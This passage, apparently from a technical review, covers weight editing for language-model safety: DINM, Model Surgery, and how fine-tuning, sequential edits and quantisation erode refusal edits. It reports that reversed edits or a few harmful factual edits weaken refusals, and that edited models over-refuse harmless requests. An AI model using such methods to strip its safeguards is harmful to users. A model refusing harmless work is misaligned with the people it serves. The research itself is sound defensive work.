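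Refusal directions in some African languages are much less similar to the English one. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average activation for safe prompts from that for harmful ones in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and measured how much of the English refusal direction the result contained. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5, it was under 10% for every language except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. Liang and colleagues' formula uses examples from each language, so the directions don't have to match. It still requires harmful and harmless prompts to produce different activations within the language, and the later layers to respond to the English neurons as they would in English.

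Changing safety features can also change the language a model answers in. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (*When Safety Speaks a Language*, 2026) replaced features linked to harmful answers in Vietnamese with their Chinese counterparts during generation, and suppressed the Vietnamese features linked to safe answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of lines written in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the two languages' harm features were much less alike, the share hardly changed. When they chose Qwen features with little connection to language, the answers stayed in Vietnamese, but the rate of harmful answers fell by 2.4 points instead of 4.0.

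Similar representations can therefore make a transfer more disruptive if the same features encode both harm and the language. Upadhyaya and Sikdar intervened at runtime, but they expect the same problem when a developer edits the weights of a model where safety and language overlap. A safety classifier could rate a Chinese refusal of a Vietnamese request as a success, so tests of a multilingual edit should also check which language the model answers in.

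## Detoxifying a model by editing: DINM and Model Surgery

Amplifying a model's refusal components leaves in place whatever produces the harmful text. In detoxification, researchers instead try to find that source in the weights and weaken it. They use "toxic" for both offensive language, such as a slur in the continuation of a comment, and compliance with harmful requests.

*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), a method for dealing with harmful requests. It is designed to work from a single example consisting of an attack prompt, an unsafe answer and a safe refusal.

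### Finding and tuning a "toxic layer"

DINM runs the model on the safe answer and the unsafe one and compares the residual stream h after each layer. It treats the layer with the largest distance ‖h(safe) − h(unsafe)‖ as the toxic layer. In Mistral-7B, this was the last layer, 32, for all 1,350 test examples. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, it was layer 29 for 1,147 of them and layer 30 or 32 for the rest.

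This rule probably favours late layers whatever the behaviour. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so the vectors and the distances between them tend to grow with depth. A large distance also doesn't prove that the layer causes the unsafe answer.

DINM then trains only the down-projection of the chosen layer, about 45 million weights in Llama-2-7B, for ten steps. The training minimises

0.1 × L(edit) + L(keep)

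L(edit) is −log P(safe answer | attack), which falls as that answer becomes more likely. L(keep) measures how much the edited model's next-token predictions on one harmless request differ from the original's. A single request constrains 45 million weights only slightly, and removing L(keep) made little difference. Llama's score on a trivia test rose from 53.4% to 54.8%, and Mistral's fell from 47.5% to 46.1%.

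DINM also appends a short instruction to every user's request, telling the model to answer correctly if the request is reasonable. This adds some computation at inference. The table separates the effects of the instruction and the edit, using the average share of safe answers across five kinds of attack.

| Model | Neither | Instruction only | Edit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 43.7% | 64.8% | 81.7% | 88.6% |
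| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | 71.6% | 80.3% | 96.6% |

The edit does most of the work, but the instruction alone achieves about half the total gain.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that finding the right layer is essential, because editing a random layer of Mistral instead cut the average from 96.6% to 67.9%. The random layer was layer 1, judging by identical figures in their appendix. Editing layer 15 gave 76.7% and layer 31 gave 77.6%, only slightly better than the instruction alone. The edit therefore worked well only in the last layer, whose output goes almost directly into the choice of the next word. Training that layer could make the words of a refusal more likely without removing anything toxic.

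### SafeEdit and the original scores

To test DINM, Wang, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called SafeEdit, with 540 harmful questions in nine categories and 48 attack prompts to wrap around them. They edited a fresh copy of the model on each test item, then tried the same attack, the question without the attack, and new combinations of questions and attacks. A classifier trained on hand-labelled answers classified each response as safe or unsafe, with about 97% accuracy.

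On the four kinds of input that differed from the edited example, the share of safe answers rose from 43.5% to 86.7% for Llama-2 and from 47.3% to 96.8% for Mistral. The trivia score fell by about 2 points for Llama-2 and 4 for Mistral.

The gains also held when each edited model was tested on a whole test set. Three Llama-2 models, each edited with ten steps on a different example, gave 84.3%, 87.5% and 92.8% safe answers, compared with 66.1% for the unedited model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of good and bad answers, needed a full training set and gave 84.2%, slightly less than the weakest of the three edits.

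Wang, Zhang and colleagues also suggest that DINM erases toxicity, whereas ordinary training only bypasses it. They found that the edited matrix in Mistral became 2.72% less toxic according to a linear probe, and that the activations entering it did not change. Those activations couldn't have changed for a given input, because DINM alters nothing before that matrix. The 2.72% drop is therefore their only evidence for erasure, which they present as a hypothesis.

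In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that toxicity sits in a few removable places. They switched off the 500 MLP output vectors that most resembled a toxicity probe, but on a scale from 0 to 1, toxicity fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B. The remaining vectors can combine to produce the same toxic direction, and a vector that promotes harmless words can promote swear words when its neuron's activation is negative. Their edit instead removes a set of toxic directions from the MLP weights of every layer.

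### Safe answers that are not answers

The original DINM paper suggests that editing caused some problems. Edited Mistral models usually apologised and said they had no opinions when asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court. In another example, the edited model declined a harmful request and then repeated one sentence about illegality over and over, which the evaluation counted as safe. Some attacks produced no text, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues treated as neutral, although they acknowledged that ignoring a user is a poor response.

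Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) retested DINM in *Adaptive Detoxification*. They added a comparison of the model's answers to harmless requests before and after the edit, in which a similarity of 100 means the answers kept their meaning. They also measured fluency on harmless requests, whereas the original DINM paper measured it on attacks. Pairs in the table show values before and after the edit.

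| Model | Safe answers to new attacks (%) | Similarity on harmless requests | Fluency | Trivia score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 33.0 / 99.4 | 3.9 | 7.89 / 1.20 | 64.8 / 63.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5 / 86.7 | 13.6 | 7.66 / 3.43 | 55.2 / 53.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 20.6 / 74.0 | 66.2 | 7.41 / 6.69 | 59.2 / 59.6 |

Llama-3 has the best safety score but is useless as an assistant. When asked what food to give a sick girlfriend, it refused and then kept repeating that it was sorry. Its trivia score fell by less than 2 points because trivia answers, like MMLU answers, are too short to reveal this repetition.

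Lu and colleagues' own method, ToxEdit, keeps the original matrix alongside an edited copy and uses a classifier to send only requests that look harmful through the copy. On Llama-3, this raised similarity on harmless requests to 95.4. Similarity fell to 6.7 when the classifier was removed and every request went through the edited matrix. Because the classifier has to run during inference, ToxEdit loses the main advantage of a weight edit in order to limit the edit's effect on ordinary users.

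### How often detoxification is real

Dong and colleagues measured how much of the apparent safety comes from degenerate text. They applied DINM and FT-M, the fine-tuning edit, to six models, using five learning rates and 1 to 15 editing steps. A detector flagged severe repetition, meaning one token filling the answer, phrases recurring throughout, or a loop at the end. It doesn't detect empty answers or fluent nonsense, so the actual damage could be greater.

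With a learning rate of 0.0005 and ten steps, the settings from the original paper's Llama-2 experiments, DINM eliminated nearly all unsafe answers. But Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B produced almost nothing except repetition, and only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable degeneration. This rate is high for Mistral, for which the original paper used one 50 times lower, but lower rates didn't solve the problem. At those rates, unsafe answers declined slowly as the number of steps increased, but repetition also rose, and the improvement levelled off well before the attacks stopped working.

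Dong and colleagues therefore chose settings for each model by counting unsafe answers and repetitive ones. The best settings ranged from 2 steps for Mistral to 14 for Llama-2. Even these didn't carry over reliably to new data, since results in English changed when the team switched to a different set of attacks.

They next edited each model on ten unsafe examples in sequence, testing it on all ten after every edit. Failures fell steadily only in Llama-2-7B. Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen3 became repetitive. In Ministral, the edits interfered with one another and unsafe answers increased. Qwen2 got worse after more than eight edits.

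Dong and colleagues translated 100 attacks into eight languages, including French, Chinese, Bengali and Malay. They first edited and tested each model in the same language, then edited in English and tested in the others. DINM on Qwen2-7B was the only combination that worked consistently. On the other models DINM became much less effective, especially in Bengali and Hindi, and it sometimes made them less safe. The table shows how many of Qwen2's 100 responses human annotators judged unsafe.

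| Language of edit | Language of test | Before | After DINM | After FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 88 | 3 | 29 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 90 | 3 | 82 |
| English | Chinese | 90 | 2 | 41 |

Dong and colleagues write that FT-M shows little evidence of transfer between languages, but in this table an English edit made Chinese answers safer than a Chinese edit did. Some of that improvement may come from degenerate text, since FT-M makes Qwen2 repetitive and the table counts only unsafe answers.

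The evidence supports a narrower version of the original claim, that one example and a few training steps can make at least one model resist a wide range of attacks, in several languages, without obvious loops. Even for Qwen2 the evidence is incomplete, because Dong and colleagues tested only attacks and didn't measure over-refusal.

### Model Surgery: switching on inactive neurons

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Model Surgery*, a different team from the one behind DINM, edit weights without training the model. Their method has three steps:

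1. Train a linear probe to recognise a behaviour. For toxicity, they fed online comments through the model, averaged the last layer's output over the tokens of each comment, and fitted a classifier. It was right 89.75% of the time on new comments. Call its toxic direction w.
2. Compare w with the rows of every gate projection, the matrix in a Llama-style MLP that controls how strongly each neuron fires. Select the 16,384 rows, out of 352,256, that point most nearly in the opposite direction. Their neurons tend to stay inactive when the model is producing toxic text.
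3. Add αw to each selected row, with α = 1.08 for toxicity.

For an input x, the edit changes a selected neuron's gate value from vᵀx to vᵀx + αwᵀx. Suppose α = 1.08. If a toxic context gives vᵀx = −1.5 and wᵀx = 2, the value rises to 0.66 and the neuron switches on. In a mathematics problem, where wᵀx might be 0.1, the value rises by only 0.11. Wang, Yue and colleagues found that the probe was almost at right angles to the average activations for mathematics and other general tasks, which would explain why the edit has little effect on them.

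As the analysis of WAQS showed, an affine edit to a matrix that writes to the residual stream can't act as a gate. Model Surgery comes closer to gating because it changes the inputs of neurons that are already non-linear. Its weakness is that it assumes neurons inactive during toxic text will, once activated, steer the model away from such text, and it tests this assumption only through the results.

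The edit changes 67 million weights, about 1% of Llama-2-7B. It took half an hour and 29.6 GB of memory on one A100, most of it for the probe, compared with 6.9 hours and 38.1 GB for LoRA fine-tuning or DPO. The edit was therefore about 14 times as fast, although the figure in the paper's text is 4.8. Blum and colleagues measured a 1.84% overhead for steering. If the edit replaced that steering, it would save the half GPU-hour it took after 27 GPU-hours of serving, not counting testing.

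### Toxicity, jailbreaks and utility

RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen contain prompts that tend to elicit toxic continuations. The table gives toxicity, GSM8K and MMLU scores as percentages, before and after the edit. Perplexity is measured on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen | GSM8K | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4 / 5.2 | 79.1 / 39.9 | 14.6 / 14.4 | 41.7 / 41.7 | 6.10 / 6.53 |
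| Mistral-7B | 46.9 / 7.7 | 83.1 / 32.5 | 42.8 / 42.5 | 59.9 / 59.5 | 5.83 / 6.02 |
| Llama-2-70B | 43.5 / 11.8 | 84.2 / 67.7 | 45.8 / 43.8 | 64.3 / 63.7 | 3.68 / 4.04 |

The GSM8K scores are good evidence that the edit didn't cause a general collapse, particularly for Mistral, which started with more ability than Llama-2-7B. DPO on Llama-2-7B came fairly close to the edit on RealToxicityPrompts, at 8.5%, and kept slightly more utility, but left ToxiGen at 68.7%.

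On RealToxicityPrompts, the choice of rows mattered less than the direction added to them. Adding w to randomly chosen rows cut toxicity from 51.4% to 15.0%, while adding a random direction to the selected rows cut it only to 41.2%. On ToxiGen, however, editing random rows barely helped, leaving toxicity at 74.5%.

For jailbreaks, Wang, Yue and colleagues trained the probe on 500 responses to attack prompts, a mix of refusals and harmful answers. The edit raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate from 64.6% to 77.4%, compared with 73.7% after LoRA fine-tuning. The model's score fell from 22.2% to 20.6% on GSM8K and from 45.6% to 42.2% on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test. The researchers didn't measure refusals of harmless requests. Applying the edit in the opposite direction lowered the refusal rate to 49.5% with no loss of average utility.

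### Scoring safety and fluency on the same outputs

Loops can greatly distort a toxicity score. Suppose a model answers half of all attacks unsafely, and an edit turns nine in ten of its answers, chosen at random, into loops. The unsafe rate falls from 50% to 5%, a 90% reduction, even though the edit has not trained the model to be any safer.

Model Surgery's utility tests can't rule out some of this, because they use different text from the toxicity tests. WikiText perplexity measures how well the edited model predicts articles that people wrote, not how well it writes after a hateful prompt, which is where the edit is supposed to act. The sample outputs in the paper are mixed. After a series of insults about Native Americans, the edited model gave a sensible continuation, calling them the original people of the land. After a similar series about Chinese people, it wrote that "we will be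 in china in 10 minutes", which isn't toxic but doesn't make sense as a continuation.

*CausalDetox* (2026) scores toxicity and fluency on the same generated text. It measures fluency with perplexity and a language model judge, which rates outputs 0 for gibberish, 1 for awkward and 2 for fluent. The judge is necessary because the perplexity is computed by the same model that generated the text. A model stuck in a loop assigns high probability to the next repetition, so its perplexity can be very low even though the text is repetitive.

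The same problem can arise during editing. *FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs a model one toxic passage at a time and keeps each change only if the rewritten passage is no more toxic than before, a check that nonsense would pass. It limits the size of the edits and reports only minor increases in perplexity, but checking each passage for coherence as well would let the system reject a damaging edit immediately.

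Responses to attack prompts should be scored by the share that are both safe and coherent. Dong and colleagues' failure count is a simple version of this score. Responses to harmless requests should be tested separately for coherence and helpfulness, since even a fluent refusal of a harmless request is a failure. Recording the length of each response would also help, since a response stuck in a loop can run to the token limit, which was 600 in the DINM experiments.

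## What further edits, fine-tuning and quantisation do to an edited model

Most models are changed again after a safety edit. A developer may correct outdated facts, a customer may fine-tune the model on company documents, or an engineer may quantise the weights, rounding them to fewer bits so that the model runs faster. Each change can alter the matrices that hold the safety edit. Much of the research on how these changes affect earlier edits is about edited facts, so it is only indirect evidence about refusals.

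### When edits accumulate

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) edited facts one at a time, applying each edit to the weights left by the previous one, and tested general ability as the edits accumulated. They used ROME, MEMIT, PMET (which is similar to MEMIT), KN (which adjusts neurons linked to a fact) and MEND (which trains a second network to turn gradients into weight changes). The table gives MMLU scores in per cent. Before editing, Llama-2-7B scored 45.9 and Mistral-7B scored 62.3.

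| Method and model | 10 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 500 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KN, Llama-2-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ROME, Llama-2-7B | 45.7 | 27.0 | 0.1 | not given |
| MEMIT, Llama-2-7B | 45.7 | 45.7 | 44.3 | 0 |
| MEND, Llama-2-7B | 45.7 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| PMET, Llama-2-7B | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.6 |
| PMET, Mistral-7B | 62.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By 500 edits, models edited with MEMIT scored zero on all four ability tests. Guessing would give 25%, so a score of zero means that the model no longer produces a readable answer. After 10,000 edits, models returned empty strings or random characters. MEMIT had worked for 10,000 facts in GPT-J when it solved for them all together, so the number of separate updates seems to matter more than the number of facts.

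Long answers seem to suffer first when a model is edited, although Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that editing harms all abilities about equally. In their own tests, 100 MEMIT edits lowered Llama-2-7B's MMLU score by 1.6 points and its GSM8K score by almost a third, from 14.4% to 9.9%.

In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) attribute the harm to weight changes that are too large and overfit the model to the new facts. Their remedy, RECT, keeps the entries of an update that change the weights most, relative to their original values, and sets the rest to zero. RECT preserved over 94% of the editing performance and reduced the side effects.

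Later work found that even single edits succeed less often than earlier tests had suggested. The usual test gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer as it writes, and cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer. A model therefore passes even if it writes "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then keeps repeating the name. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2025) tested six methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat without either aid. They succeeded on 38.5% of single edits on average, compared with about 96% in earlier reports.

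After 1,000 edits in sequence, average success across three models was about 9%. FT-M, the fine-tuning edit, reached 40.5%, while the other methods averaged under 3%. But after FT-M's edits, Llama-3-8B gave the expected answer to only 0.4% of unrelated questions. New edits also overwrote old ones. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches, success on the first batch fell sharply as later batches were added. A developer who adds factual corrections after a refusal edit could lose the refusals in the same way.

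### Harmless edits that weaken refusals

Li, Liu and colleagues also report that a few dozen factual edits compromise safety, but a broken model can score higher on one of their two safety tests than it did before editing. In this test, the model labels statements as hateful or not, and the badly damaged models often score exactly 43.33% or 56.67%. These two scores add up to 100%, as they would if some models labelled every statement hateful and others labelled every statement not hateful. After 100 ROME edits, Mistral-7B scored zero on MMLU, but its score on this safety test rose from 42.5% to 56.7%.

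In *SAME*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested safety more directly by asking edited models harmful questions and classifying the answers. The edits changed ordinary facts and had no harmful content. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B, which was 12.3% before any editing. AlphaEdit and NSE are newer factual editing methods, and SAME is the team's own method.

| Edits | AlphaEdit | NSE | MEMIT | SAME |
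|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12.3 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 12.0 |
| 1,500 | 16.7 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| 2,000 | 21.0 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 12.6 |
| 2,500 | 17.9 | 16.4 | 14.9 | 12.6 |

With AlphaEdit, unsafe answers rose by about 70% after 2,000 edits. The rate later fell to 17.9%, but this is probably not a recovery, since Wang and colleagues suspect that the model was losing ability in general. The effect also depends on the method and the model. On Qwen3-4B, the rate of unsafe answers started at 9.7% and reached 15.6% after 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit. With MEMIT it never exceeded 10.7%, a change small enough to be chance. MEMIT also kept working through many more edits here than in the 2024 tests, possibly because each update contained many facts.

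A few harmful edits do far more damage than thousands of harmless ones. Wang and colleagues mixed harmless edits with ones that teach the model to go along with harmful questions, for instance by answering "Yes" when asked if it is racist. When the harmful edits made up 5% of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama-3-8B, unsafe answers rose from 14.0% to 45.0%. Anyone who runs a stream of factual corrections therefore needs to screen it for harmful edits.

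These experiments measure refusals that the models learned in their original training. Refusals installed by an earlier weight edit could be more or less robust.

### Protecting other behaviour with a null space

AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues, tries to prevent side effects by limiting which input directions an edit can use. An edit adds ΔW to a matrix W, so an input k that used to give Wk now gives Wk + ΔWk. If ΔWk is zero, the output for that input stays the same. To arrange this for many inputs at once, the method follows three steps:

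1. Run the model on text whose processing should not change, and collect the inputs that reach the matrix as the columns of K₀.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition to K₀K₀ᵀ. This separates the directions that these inputs use from those that they hardly use. Put the hardly used directions in the columns of U.
3. Form the projector P = UUᵀ, and multiply every update by P on the right.

For a preserved input, Pk is close to zero, so the update has almost no effect. The unused directions are called the null space.

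Suppose inputs have three values and the preserved examples use only the first two. P then sets the first two values of any input to zero, so the edit can use only the third. AlphaEdit also penalises large updates, so an edit fitted to one input k produces only a fraction a / (1 + a) of the intended change, where a is the squared length of Pk. That fraction is half for the input (2, 1, 1), where a = 1, and about 1% for (2, 1, 0.1), where a = 0.01.

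The projection protects only the kinds of input in K₀. General-knowledge text would contain few refusals, which may be why AlphaEdit didn't preserve them. Wang and colleagues therefore build P from both 20,000 Wikipedia samples and harmful questions that the model already answers safely.

SAME also pushes each edit towards safety. The team gave the model the same harmful questions under two instructions, one that made it comply and one that made it refuse. They fitted a linear map T from the complying activations to the refusing ones. For an activation h, the safety direction is T(h) − h, scaled to length 1. SAME rewards agreement with this direction both when it chooses the activation that should produce the new fact and when it computes the weight update.

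When a fifth of the edits to Llama-3-8B were harmful, 54.1% of the model's answers were unsafe after editing with AlphaEdit, compared with 42.0% for SAME without the safety direction and 31.7% for the full method. The wider projector and the safety direction therefore seem to contribute about equally to the improvement, but the model edited with full SAME is still far less safe than the unedited one. For Qwen3-4B, SAME's preparation took 39 minutes on one GPU, after which it edited about as fast as AlphaEdit.

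SAME rewards movement towards refusal during every factual edit, but the paper gives no over-refusal rate. Unsafe answers from Qwen3-4B fell from 9.1% to 5.8% over 3,500 harmless edits, which could be a real gain in safety or a sign that the model is starting to refuse more requests of every kind.

### A null-space edit for refusal

Sun and colleagues tested whether AlphaEdit could install refusal itself. They edited the down-projection matrix of one MLP layer, a third of the way through Llama-2-7B. The keys were the matrix's inputs on harmful prompts, and the values were the MLP block's outputs during refusals. The edit was meant to preserve the matrix's outputs on ordinary instructions.

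The edit barely changed refusals under attack, which went from 49.9% to 50.3%, compared with 88.2% for Steer2Edit. Utility went from 35.5% to 35.0%. A similar test on truthfulness in Llama-3-8B also showed almost no effect, with the TruthfulQA score moving from 40.3% to 39.9%. Sun and colleagues conclude that null-space constraints are too restrictive for controlling behaviour.

The more widespread a behaviour is, the harder it is to change without affecting anything else. An edit to one fact can use whatever is unusual about a name such as "Space Needle". Harmful requests use the same grammar and mostly the same words as harmless ones, so much of their input to any matrix lies in directions that the projector blocks, like the input (2, 1, 0.1) in the example. Fitting the edit to more prompts helps, since 100 identical copies of that input would raise its share from 1% to 50%. But the edit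 then has to respond so strongly to the third value that it would also greatly change the matrix's output for a harmless input with even a small amount of that value.

But the test can't show that the constraint caused the failure. Editing one layer may not be enough to change a behaviour that involves many, with or without the constraint. The adaptation also left out the search that ROME and its successors use to find a value that produces the desired text. Sun and colleagues instead used outputs recorded during refusals, which may not cause a refusal when they appear in one layer while the model reads a prompt. Running the same edit without the projector P would have tested whether the constraint was responsible, since a failure there would have ruled it out as the cause.

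Other results also count against a general verdict. AlphaSteer pushes the model towards refusal while leaving activations on benign prompts almost unchanged. Liang and colleagues' multilingual edit worked in most languages, though it used only a penalty to limit changes in how the model processes harmless inputs. A penalty of adjustable strength may suit refusal better than a hard projection.

### Fine-tuning after an edit

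In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts into models, fine-tuned the models on unrelated questions and checked which edits survived. They tested 254 combinations of model, method and data. The table shows the percentage of edits that succeeded when each model received 1,000 edits and was then fine-tuned on common-sense questions.

| Model and edit | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
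|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

LoRA removed some edits in every case. Full fine-tuning left the edits in GPT-J almost intact but ruined those in Llama-2, so a developer can't assume that edits will survive either kind of training. Some of the worst results may reflect a general change in how the model answers more than the loss of particular facts, because the scores stayed steady regardless of the number of edits. On the set of facts used for this table, GPT2-XL and Llama-2 scored between 18% and 25% after AlphaEdit and full fine-tuning, whether they had received 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits. On a second set of facts, Llama-2 scored about 48% each time.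 *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) also found that the survival of edits depends on both the editing method and the fine-tuning task.

AlphaEdit's edits were usually more fragile than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because AlphaEdit places its edits in the null space, whose directions other knowledge doesn't use, so fine-tuning can overwrite them without penalty. This is plausible for LoRA, which starts from random directions. It fits full fine-tuning less well, because plain gradient descent changes a matrix only along the input directions that the training data use. If the data never use the edit's directions, the edit should remain intact.

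They also found that fine-tuning only the layers the edit had not touched removed more edits than fine-tuning all the layers, which points to a different cause. Some of those untouched layers come before the edited matrix and supply its input. Once they change, the input for "Space Needle" may no longer match the key, and the edit then fails even though the edited weights have not changed.

Safety edits could be exposed to the same problem, since most of them also respond to particular input directions. They might be sturdier than factual edits, because a refusal edit has to cover a broad range of inputs and could keep working on many of them after a small shift. But fine-tuning can weaken refusals even in an unedited model. If one developer does both, it makes sense to fine-tune first and edit last. Steer2Edit takes minutes to recompute, and contrastive weight steering can correct some kinds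 of drift after training. This doesn't help when customers fine-tune a checkpoint that a company edited before release.

### How rounding can erase an edit

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a small number of levels, so the checkpoint needs 8 or 4 bits per weight instead of 16, and the GPU reads less from memory for every token. At 4 bits, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 3.5 GB instead of 14 GB, and an A100 could in principle read it in 1.7 milliseconds instead of 7. This reduction is much larger than the 1.84% that Blum and colleagues measured for runtime steering, so a developer who edits weights for speed will probably want to quantise them too.

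Suppose quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest of a set of levels 0.1 apart. An edit that raises a weight from 0.32 to 0.34 disappears, because both values round to 0.3. If the edit raises a weight from 0.34 to 0.36, the rounded value jumps from 0.3 to 0.4, five times the intended change. Over many weights, these errors partly cancel. If the weights are spread evenly between levels, an increase of 0.02 pushes one weight in five up by 0.1, which averages to 0.02. A consistent change to thousands of weights can therefore survive in a noisier form. But if the change is tiny compared with the gap between levels, so few weights move that little of the edit may be left.

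The clearest evidence comes from unlearning, which trains a model to forget certain text or knowledge. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that much of what models had unlearned came back after quantisation to 4 bits. Its explanation is that a change to a weight is lost unless it is larger than the gap between quantisation levels. Smaller changes can survive, as the jump from 0.3 to 0.4 shows, but a wider gap makes this less likely, and the gap at 4 bits is about 16 times as wide as at 8 bits.

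*QUAIL* (2026) measured an average weight change of 0.00003 after unlearning, while adjacent 4-bit quantisation levels were 0.268 apart. Depending on the comparison method, 99.94% to 100% of the weights rounded to the same level as before unlearning. The 0.268 gap comes from using a single scale for the whole model, which overstates the problem because practical quantisers usually set a finer scale for each row or small group of weights.

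Unlearning methods make only small changes to the weights, to preserve the model's utility, so quantisation can easily round those changes away. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives typical learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.0000001.

Making the change withstand quantisation can make the model less useful. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) scores 4-bit models on how much text from a set of books they can reproduce. The original model scored 85.3, and a model that had unlearned the books with a standard method still scored 70.9. SURE, a method designed to withstand quantisation, lowered this score to 16.1, but the score for knowledge the model was supposed to keep fell from 50.4 to 34.9.

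Some unlearning survives quantisation. *KUDA* (2026) removed hazardous knowledge, which is closer to safety than books are, by changing the model's internal representations. The knowledge did not return at 8 or 4 bits, although utility fell somewhat at 4 bits. *DurableUn* (2026) found that 4-bit rounding undid unlearning stored in a separate LoRA adapter. A model with the adapter merged into its weights behaved differently, so results for adapters are a poor guide to an edited checkpoint.

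### Would a refusal edit survive?

If quantisation rounds away a refusal edit, the model goes back to its original refusals, which may be adequate for plain requests but weak against jailbreaks. Rounding away an unlearning update instead brings back the knowledge it was meant to remove.

Many safety edits are also much larger. A training-free edit 4% as large as its matrix changes a typical weight by 4%. If the largest weight in a row is five times the typical one, a common 4-bit rule sets the gap between levels at a seventh of the largest weight, or 0.71 of a typical weight. About one weight in 18 then moves to a new level. With *QUAIL*'s figures, the same calculation gives about one in 9,000. DINM should also leave larger changes than most unlearning, since its learning rate on Llama-2 was at least 50 times higher.

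Chu and colleagues' scaling edit is even more likely to survive quantisation. If a quantiser gives a head's weights their own scale, doubling those weights also doubles the gap between levels, so the rounded weights come out exactly twice as large. Edits that spread small changes over many weights, including those from short fine-tuning runs, are more vulnerable to rounding. These estimates come from arithmetic, and only testing refusals on the quantised model can confirm them.

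Runtime steering mostly avoids the problem, because the software adds the vector to the activations, which many 4-bit systems keep at 16 bits. A constant vector stored in a bias has the same advantage if the quantiser leaves biases unquantised.

### Which step should come first

*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) tested 417 combinations of factual editing, unlearning and compression, mainly on Llama-3-8B. Compression tended to weaken both edits and unlearning. Losses of edited facts were steepest between 4 and 2 bits.

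Editing before quantising worked better with GPTQ, but quantising before editing worked better with AWQ. In these experiments, a model quantised first had to be quantised again after the edit, because its weights had to be restored to an editable format. Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, generally worked better before editing. Pruning after a fine-tuning edit destroyed the new facts much faster.

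No single order therefore suits every tool, and the evidence for these order effects comes from edits to facts. For a refusal edit, the developer can try both orders and compare each result with a quantised copy of the unedited model, since a comparison with the 16-bit original would mix the effect of the edit with that of rounding. Kolbeinsson and colleagues also found that general scores such as MMLU were a poor guide to whether an intervention had survived. A quantised model can keep its MMLU score and lose the edit, so the developer has to repeat the refusal and over-refusal tests on the checkpoint that will serve users.
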